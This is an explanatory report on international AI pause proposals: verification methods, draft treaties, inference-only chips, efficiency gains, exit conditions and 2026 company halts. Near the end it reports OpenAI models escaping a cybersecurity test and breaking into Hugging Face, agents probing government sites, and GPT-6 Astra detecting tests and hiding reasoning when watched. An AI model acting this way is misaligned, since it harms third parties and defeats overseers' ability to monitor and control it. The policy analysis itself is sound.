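| Slow connections between groups of chips | Needed minor changes to existing technology | Inspectors need physical access and continuous monitoring |
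| Secure processors attached to chips | Under two years for one version, which could fit existing chips | A state might defeat the protection |
| Running samples of declared work again | Needed shared, trusted computers | Neither side may trust the computers |
| Testing models inside secure hardware | Minimal versions expected soon | Existing chips may not withstand a state, and the tests themselves are immature |
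| AI systems that refuse to help break agreements | A few years for models of that time | Perhaps extremely hard for more capable models |

According to one report on verifying AI agreements, governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to very soon, assuming strong political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. The report also says that the vast majority of its methods need years of research, and that proving the absence of a large training run looks difficult.

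Two years later, most of that research still hasn't been done. Somebody could have finished the secure processor by now if work had begun in earnest in 2024. Fithian says the tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become really solid. Fortune (2026) reported that the frontier company employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build these tools. Fist and colleagues list the technology among the things governments should speed up, and their full report for the Institute for Progress proposes using talks with China to prepare verification measures.

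### What inspectors would learn

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an agreement doesn't have to wait for these tools. It proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have broad access to the buildings and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. They would use the systems that companies already run to monitor their own staff and computers. The inspectors could probably enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems do research on their own, which nobody could check by counting chips.

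Human inspectors could start work sooner than engineers could perfect a tamper-proof chip, but they would see how the best models work. A Chinese inspector who read OpenAI's code for a year would learn much of what Chinese companies need to catch up, and would remember it after the pause ended. American officials would probably refuse inspections for that reason alone. Inspectors inside known companies would also learn nothing about a secret project elsewhere.

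*Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites missile-site inspections under the 1987 INF Treaty as a precedent. Those inspectors counted and measured missiles, which taught them little about how to make better ones. The closest equivalent for AI would be to count chips and inspect cables. The more ambitious tools could confirm what a chip was doing without showing the inspector the work itself. Until those tools are ready, governments will have to choose between weak checks and checks that reveal secrets.

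Armies and intelligence agencies use AI chips too. If a pause exempted their data centres, a government could train a forbidden model in one of them. Otherwise, foreign inspectors would have to enter some of the most secret buildings in the country. A treaty could require military data centres to use slow connections between groups of chips and let inspectors check only the cables, but generals may well object even to that.

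In Gan's model, rivals can sustain a pause only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. In Gan's example, doubling the monitoring costs rules out cooperation from the start. These costs cover money and effort but not the risk that inspectors take secrets home, which could matter more to both governments.

### Insiders and spies

A secret project stays secret only if everyone who works on it keeps quiet. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. A project with 500 staff then has less than a 1% chance of staying secret for a year, while one with 50 has about a 60% chance. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work, and informers can reveal almost any kind of cheating, which counting chips cannot. A treaty could protect informers from prosecution and offer them asylum.

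In a dictatorship the chance is probably much lower than 1%. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons programme, had more than 50,000 employees and ran for 16 years before one of them defected and exposed it. If it had that many staff throughout, that is one defection per 800,000 years of work. At that rate, a project with 500 people would stay secret for 1,600 years on average. Whistleblowers would therefore be much more likely to expose American cheating than Chinese cheating.

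Intelligence services can partly make up for this. They can watch for unusual electricity use, follow shipments of equipment and intercept messages. They can also notice what has gone missing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be building a bomb. Someone might similarly notice if well-known AI researchers stopped publishing and changing jobs. Fithian thinks that if the intelligence services of both powers were determined to find out, it would be very hard for a country to build its own chip industry in secret, but foreign spies did miss most of Biopreparat.

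### A treaty with a low ceiling

Scher and colleagues at MIRI combine nearly all these methods in their November 2025 draft treaty. The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other powers, and a technical body would coordinate the rules and inspections. Both governments could also use their own intelligence services to check compliance. Scher and colleagues want almost every country to join. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

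The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low enough that retraining DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would be illegal, though people could keep using it. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious ceiling because nobody knows how large a run would produce a dangerous model. They would let the parties change the thresholds later.

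Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and move large groups of them into monitored sites. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the rate used above, they would take nearly five years to reach the ceiling but only 18 days to reach the size that requires approval. The 16-chip limit would therefore help enforce the ban, but officials would need other ways to find undeclared medium-sized runs.

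The treaty's most unusual part limits research. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it necessary, because better methods would eventually let someone build a dangerous model on permitted hardware. They would ban work that leads towards more capable general AI or makes the treaty harder to verify, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for officials to interview many of them. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

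Limits on research are probably the hardest part of a pause to enforce. A theorist needs little equipment, and a government that wanted to break the rule could employ people unknown to foreign officials. Interviews will also reveal less as AI systems take over more of the research.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. They propose starting with transparency and measures that build confidence between states, and adding stricter obligations as political support grows. Arms control has often developed that way. The risk is that the number of chips to find grows with each year of preparation.

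Members would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed outside the agreement. A country caught working towards superintelligence would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions to stop the spread of weapons. The threat would have to be credible even against a nuclear power.

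They acknowledged that the treaty would give up America's lead and some useful technology, might leak sensitive information, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. They also found it hard to predict how well the measures would work against a covert state project. They designed the treaty to take effect before anyone had trained a model that was dangerous merely to run, or that could substantially automate AI research, because once such a model existed, governments would have to control inference as well. That condition looks less likely to hold in December 2026 than it did when they wrote.

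### Chips that cannot train

The ten-year plan that Holliday and Fithian describe comes from a working paper published in early October 2026. In it, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause", which would build the limit into the hardware so that inspectors would eventually have less to check. Governments would use the chokepoints to end production of chips that can train frontier models, and phase out existing ones as factories made enough inference-only chips to replace them.

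Holliday told Nautilus that training a model requires certain operations on a chip, and that an inference-only chip would restrict them. Its designers could also make it run only models that had passed safety standards. A more drastic design builds an approved model's weights into the circuit, so that the chip can run only that model.

Such chips already exist for small models. In February 2026 the start-up Taalas announced the HC1, which contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and produces up to 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. AMD, a major competitor of Nvidia, bought Taalas that August, according to the references in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026). Chinese engineers, many of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposed a similar design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025). But Llama 3.1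 8B has eight billion weights and some of the largest open models have about a trillion, so hardwiring a frontier model would take many such chips working together.

Companies have had little reason to buy hardwired chips because, as *Exstill* (2026) explains, a chip becomes obsolete as soon as its model changes, and models change every few months. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday note that a pause would remove most of this drawback. According to *AI baked into silicon*, Taalas can adapt its chip to another model in about two months by changing two of roughly 100 metal layers. That would help if people found a fault in an approved model and wanted to replace it.

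*Exstill* describes a compromise in which the chip fixes the general design of a model but loads the weights from outside. Businesses would probably prefer this, since they could update their models. But unless the chip also checked that the weights were approved, it would run any model of the same design, including one trained in secret. A fully hardwired chip avoids that problem because a cheat would need a chip factory's help to put a new model on it.

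Developers could still improve AI in some ways with hardwired chips. They could use them to generate the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs, although they would need other chips to adjust a model's weights. They could also improve the software around a fixed model. But frontier pretraining would become impractical without the old chips.

In its early years, the hardwired pause would need the same census and many of the same unfinished verification tools as the treaty. Companies would go on using the old chips until factories had made enough inference-only ones, and inspectors would have to find the old chips and check that they weren't being used for training. The plan's advantage is that this work would diminish as the old chips disappeared. Scientists who use the old chips for other purposes could work in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where they would have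 to declare what they were doing.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday add that governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly. They also warn that the companies whose models were on the approved chips could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Those companies would have a strong interest in keeping the pause going, which might make it last longer but would be unlikely to make it popular.

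### After a breach

A government could also break the pause openly, by expelling the inspectors and starting to train in its monitored data centres. Detection would not prevent that. The forum post *AI Breakout Time* therefore proposes designing a pause around the time a country would need to build a forbidden model once it had decided to try. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the same idea. They limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that it would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for a bomb. The extra time would allow other countries to act.

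For AI, breakout time depends largely on how many training-capable chips a country has kept. A country with a million could complete a run ten times the size of Astra's in about five months, and one with 100,000 would need four years. If their chips and methods are no better than those assumed here, both countries would need at least this long, because engineers would also have to connect the chips and correct mistakes.

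Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty is weak on this point. It leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using AI, and a country that rejected the treaty could quickly use those chips for training again. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories. The hardwired pause could provide much of that delay without switching off existing models, but only after most of the old chips were gone.

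Breakout time is useful only if other countries use it to respond. Inspectors reported that Iran kept to the limits for about three years, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Other countries could see this happening, and the remaining members objected and negotiated, but within a few years Iran's breakout time had fallen to weeks.

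## How long could a pause last, and how would it end?

With today's training methods, a country that kept 100,000 training chips would need about four years to complete a run ten times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model by a factor of six each year, then after three years of a pause the same country could train an equally capable model in about a week. If they only halved the compute each year, the run would take six months.

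### A limit that weakens every year

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Researchers raise it by choosing better training data or changing a model's design, for example. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need 100,000/*g*ᵗ chips after *t* years, assuming the same chips and training time.

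| Yearly growth in efficiency | Chips needed after three years | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 29,600 | 13,200 | 1,700 |
| Twofold | 12,500 | 3,100 | 98 |
| Threefold | 3,700 | 410 | 2 |
| Sixfold | 460 | 13 | Less than 1 |

The smallest numbers are unrealistic, because a large model wouldn't fit in the memory of one or two chips and nobody knows whether methods can keep improving so fast. But even at twofold growth, a project that now fills a huge data centre would fit in one room after ten years.

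Governments could keep lowering the limit on training compute as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall below 5 × 10²³ within three years to block the same models. The lower limit would also block more harmless models, and the forbidden runs would eventually fit on unmonitored equipment. MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 chips together without monitoring. At the same sixfold rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 16 in just under five years.

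A pause would slow the growth in efficiency. Companies use large training runs to test whether methods that work on small models also work on big ones, and a pause would prevent those runs. Investors would also have less reason to fund methods that nobody could use at full scale. But a limit on compute alone would still allow small experiments, and companies would have spare researchers and chips to run them. Amodei acknowledged that the research Anthropic continued during its six-week delay would make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

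Existing models would help with the research too. Pachocki writes that AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to OpenAI's most recent models, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. So methods might keep improving quickly even if many researchers left the field. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research for a pause to last more than a few months.

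Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday think a pause could last a decade or more. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would still need 10,000 after ten years only if efficiency grew by no more than 26% a year. If inspectors could reliably find projects as small as 1,000 chips, efficiency could grow by up to 58% a year. Both rates are far below even the lowest estimate of current growth, so the ten-year claim holds only if the pause also stops most progress in methods. The hardwired pause might slow that progress by removing the chips researchers use to test ideas, but nobody knows by how much. The claim that a pause could last two or three years is easier to defend. If efficiency doubled every year, a cheat would still need 12,500 chips after three years, and that many H100s cost nearly $400 million in 2025.

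### Compute or pretraining loss

Pachocki wants to limit pretraining loss, which takes better methods into account. As a model reads a text, it gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The loss is 0.69 if the probability was 50%, and 0.11 if it was 90%. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text that the model has not trained on. Perplexity, the other term used in the debate, is *e* raised to the power of that average. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 means a perplexity of about 2.5, roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens.

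Unlike a compute threshold, a cap on loss would not weaken when a company finds a better pretraining method that reaches a lower loss with the same compute. Pachocki expects further surprising abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. The monitoring milestone for crossing a limit could be a successor method to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

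In December 2026 Kaplan put numbers to the objection that such a cap misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
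|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The same cap, if imposed in 2023, would therefore have prevented little of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. It would matter more now, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved much since GPT-5.3.

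Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). A company could easily avoid the cap by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. Companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. In its automated tests, models with more pretraining also show less misaligned behaviour, with the score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

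These are strong objections to a cap on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". He had also already acknowledged that loss misses the gains from reasoning. Kaplan would add capability tests on finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and checks on how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants resident outside auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. Both want several measures, and they differ mainly over how much weight to give pretraining.

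Rival states would find a limit on loss harder to enforce than a limit on compute, because inspectors can count chips without seeing the model. OpenAI's published figures measure how well its models predict the company's internal code, and foreign inspectors could not check them without seeing that code. Using a public text would solve that problem, but a company could train its model on the text beforehand.

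A compute limit of 10²⁶ operations would be too high to stop much of today's progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less training compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the company has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ since June. A developer could reach that threshold in a month with about 10,000 chips, so inspectors enforcing a pause at that level would have to find projects a tenth the size of those at the 10²⁶ limit.

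Governments could combine the two measures by limiting compute and using loss to decide when to lower the limit. A treaty body could train a small model each year with the best published methods and measure how much less compute the model needed to reach the same loss. This test would miss any improvement that a company or a military kept secret.

### Options that governments could lose

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

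| Difficulty of reversing it | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new approaches, including models that gain ability by running for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing an AI that can operate without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training across many small sites; failure to restrict research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
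| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; governments refusing inspections; lack of credible penalties |

A government can reverse its refusal to admit inspectors, but researchers will still know any better methods they have found. It also can't easily prove that it has deleted a model, because training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that needed 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few, so if governments had to control its use, they would need to monitor even small groups of chips.

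Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, so a pause that began now might have to limit how people use existing models. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. He therefore favours taking fairly cheap precautions early, such as recording where chips are and having small customers rent computing power instead of buying the hardware.

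Barnett also wants chip production to stay concentrated, but China is working to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines. Its factories print their most advanced chips with immersion DUV machines, an older type of lithography machine that can produce 7-nanometre chips by printing a layer several times. In July 2026, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass-producing such machines and was due to deliver the first to three Chinese chipmakers by the end of the year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. That forecast may still be right about scale, because *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*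 (Li, 2026) also expects only limited commercial use at first.

China is further behind in the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that make the best chips. Reuters reported a Chinese prototype in December 2025, with working chips planned for 2028 or 2030. According to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and mass production of chips began only in 2019. The Chinese machine had made no chips as of August 2026, according to James. In October a Huawei executive confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The same month a Chinese start-up showed a light source with a claimed power of 15 watts, while ASML has had sources of about 250 watts since 2018. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* cites an estimate that the start-up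 needs three to five more years to bring its light source to market, and the light source is only one part of the machine.

China probably won't need eighteen years, because it is using methods ASML has already worked out and has reportedly hired former ASML engineers. The chokepoint will probably last through a three-year pause, but governments shouldn't count on it lasting ten years.

### Pausing early or late

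The risk of losing these options is a reason to pause early. The usual reason to pause later is that safety researchers could learn more from models closer to the dangerous ones. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly to AGI, roughly human-level AI, and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, usually gets the opposite result.

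Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. Based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, Gan assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. The model adds up the danger over time into a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ. A 75% probability corresponds to an *H* of 1.386.

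During a month's pause, safety research reduces all later danger by a fraction *m*, but the current model stays in use for another month and adds some danger of its own, *w*. If *A* is the danger still ahead, a short pause reduces the total danger by about *mA* − *w* per month. At the start, with the usual effort on safety, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The benefit shrinks as development continues. After almost 16 months, a pause adds more danger than it removes, because the current model is dangerous by then and little of the danger still lies ahead.

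If developers moved their research compute into safety work for a year at the very start, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 15%. Waiting would help noticeably only if safety research became three times as productive over the period and half of what researchers learned early became useless for later models. In that case, the best time to start would be after about nine months, which would reduce the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% with an immediate start to 27%.

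These results rest on guesses. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces danger, so Gan chose a value that fits the AI Futures Project's opinion of what regulation could achieve. The model also assumes that developers obey, that the danger ends once the final system is complete, and that a rival's only effect is to limit delay to one year. Even an early pause in the model starts when AI can already automate software engineering, so the result doesn't show that a pause in 2023 would have been better still.

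Bostrom also counts deaths that Gan's risk figures leave out. He considers only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day, so each month of delay counts as a large loss. A pause just before a model is fully deployed would be hard to enforce, because the dangerous model would already exist.

### Deciding when a pause is over

Critics of a pause complain that its supporters rarely say what would end it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, agrees that the question has had little attention, and reports that some people see the lack of consensus as a barrier to any agreement. Scher and colleagues do name several conditions, including an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work and a globally monitored project to build it cautiously. It is less clear who would decide that these conditions had been met.

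Older treaties offer little guidance on how to end a pause. Finke examined the exit clauses of agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The clauses mainly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave. The 1991 START treaty, for example, let either side withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

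An exit condition should reflect the real danger, be easy to verify, and leave governments enough freedom that they are willing to sign, but these aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it can arrive before AI has become safe. A council of experts could judge the danger, but governments might reject its verdict. A practical test can also mislead. Finke describes one in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

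Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming development, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under a compute limit, which makes five years a long time to rely on one.

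A government that agreed to pause until a safety condition was met would not know how long the pause would last. Gan considers a rule that slows development as much as necessary to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed ceiling. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the rule delays development by up to 12 months. If it is half as productive, the delay is 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 months. With a fixed end date, governments would know how long they had to wait but not how dangerous AI would be when development resumed.

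### A sudden restart

When a pause ends, companies may have far more computing power than when it began. This compute overhang could let them skip several generations of models, which safety researchers would then have had no chance to study. If factories kept producing chips and total computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, there would be 16 times as much after two years. If training methods also doubled in efficiency each year, the first new training run could be equivalent to one 64 times as large as the last run before the pause.

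Governments could reduce the overhang by stopping production of training chips, as the hardwired pause would, or by raising the limit in small steps, as Finke envisages. Small steps work only while the agreement is in force. If it collapses because one country withdraws, every company can use all its chips at once.

Gan finds that an overhang could make AI safer. In Gan's model, a year's pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it, because the developer then moves through the later stages faster and spends less time with dangerous models in use. But the model assumes that an increase in capability is equally dangerous however quickly it happens. People who worry about an overhang think sudden increases are more dangerous, and Gan acknowledges that the result could reverse if they are right.

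### A pause that never ends

Bostrom also worries that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The calculation leaves out everyone who might be born later, and extinction would be a much greater loss if they count. It also compares launching at once only with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research that makes AI less dangerous over time, waiting a few years is often better. But a government convinced of the medical benefits may refuse to sign a pause that has no clear way to end.

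A ban would be unlikely to become permanent by accident, because each improvement in AI methods would make it harder to enforce. Permanence would be more likely if governments had successfully restricted research, because they could then sustain the ban for decades. Inspectors would then have a reason to keep the ban to protect their jobs, as would the owners of approved models to protect their monopolies.

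The rule for settling disagreements would largely determine whether a pause lasted too long or ended too soon. If a pause continues until every member votes to end it, the most cautious government can keep it in force forever. If it expires unless every member votes to extend it, the government most eager to resume can end it by rejecting every proposed condition. Finke's plan uses the second rule, so it is unlikely to become a permanent ban, but development could easily restart before anyone had shown that it was safe.

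## Can the leading AI companies slow down together?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The organisers wanted a public, verifiable pause by all the important developers, and asked governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

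In The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, blames the failure of calls for a pause on competition, on investors who had yet to see returns from expensive training runs, and on China's progress. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 anyway, because nobody could have used the extra months well. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so he compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

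That is a fair point about research on models, but engineers could have spent the time building tools for companies and governments to check each other's data centres. Those tools don't depend on how capable the models are, and in July 2026 the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for them.

### Conditional promises

After the letter, companies promised to hold back if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, and other companies soon wrote their own. Under its policy, Anthropic would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and assign it a risk level. It would not release a model until the safeguards for that level were ready, and it would pause training if its safety measures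 were no longer adequate for its models.

Unlike the open letter, these policies made stopping depend on evidence about a particular model. But each company chose its own tests and could rewrite its policy. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define each risk level and its warning signs before reaching the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude 4 Opus under its third level of protection without publishing the promised warning signs for the fourth. The company told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

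80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control. In a reply to Calvin that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He had written in January 2026 that Anthropic kept drawing lines that seemed important in advance but turned out to be silly.

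Some flexibility is reasonable, because a badly chosen test could stop a harmless model. But the promises to stop alone would have required the biggest sacrifice from the companies, and those promises were supposed to hold under competitive pressure. If every company may relax its safeguards when a rival does, the least careful company can set the standard for all of them.

### The calls of 2026

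In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company declined to build powerful AI, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on.

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes it as the first explicit call by a frontier company for a globally coordinated way to pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and that engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Anthropic warned that AI might be able to build its own successors within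 two years. It wanted well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. It said that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less.

Five days later Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had proposed to stop only if others did, so the release did not strictly conflict with its call for a pause, though Fudan University sees a conflict. Still, a company gives up almost nothing by supporting such a proposal while the others show no sign of agreeing.

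Amodei's own proposal that month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was more modest. He called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He thought stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but did not want to get ahead of the evidence. Two days before Anthropic's report, OpenAI had argued in a policy paper that elected governments, rather than any one company, should decide the pace of AI development.

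*Pacing the Frontier*, a petition from people building the models, followed in July. The 2023 open letter had come mostly from people outside the leading companies. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and senior figures at Meta and Google DeepMind. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

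The petition asks for ways to slow AI development, but not for a slowdown yet. Even so, its signatories disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned response would be better than a panicked one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The petition is therefore good evidence that people inside the industry want to be able to slow down, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on when to do it.

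### OpenAI stops twice

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test. According to The Decoder, they exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, might have the answers to the test. They broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity risk level in OpenAI's own framework. During the pause, the company improved the isolation of its research systems and expanded its monitoring, which added an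 estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it covered. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller ones continued.

Altman called for industry-wide safety standards but said OpenAI would keep acting on its own in the meantime, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. No other leading company joined OpenAI's halt, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts with Meta's decision to press on.

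By 11 September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. 80,000 Hours reports that the model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The researchers who tested Astra told OpenAI they could not say whether it was safe. The August halt gave OpenAI time to secure its systems but did not settle whether Astra was ready for release.

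The second halt began on 20 September, after OpenAI's agents probed government websites in unexpected ways (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It covered the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models and ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

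These halts are the best evidence so far that a leading company can interrupt its most important work at short notice and survive commercially. But both followed accidents at OpenAI, and each lasted only about two weeks. OpenAI could decide by itself when it had repaired its systems. In a joint pause, it would have to keep waiting after it felt ready if another company or an outside inspector disagreed.

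### What Amodei proposed in September

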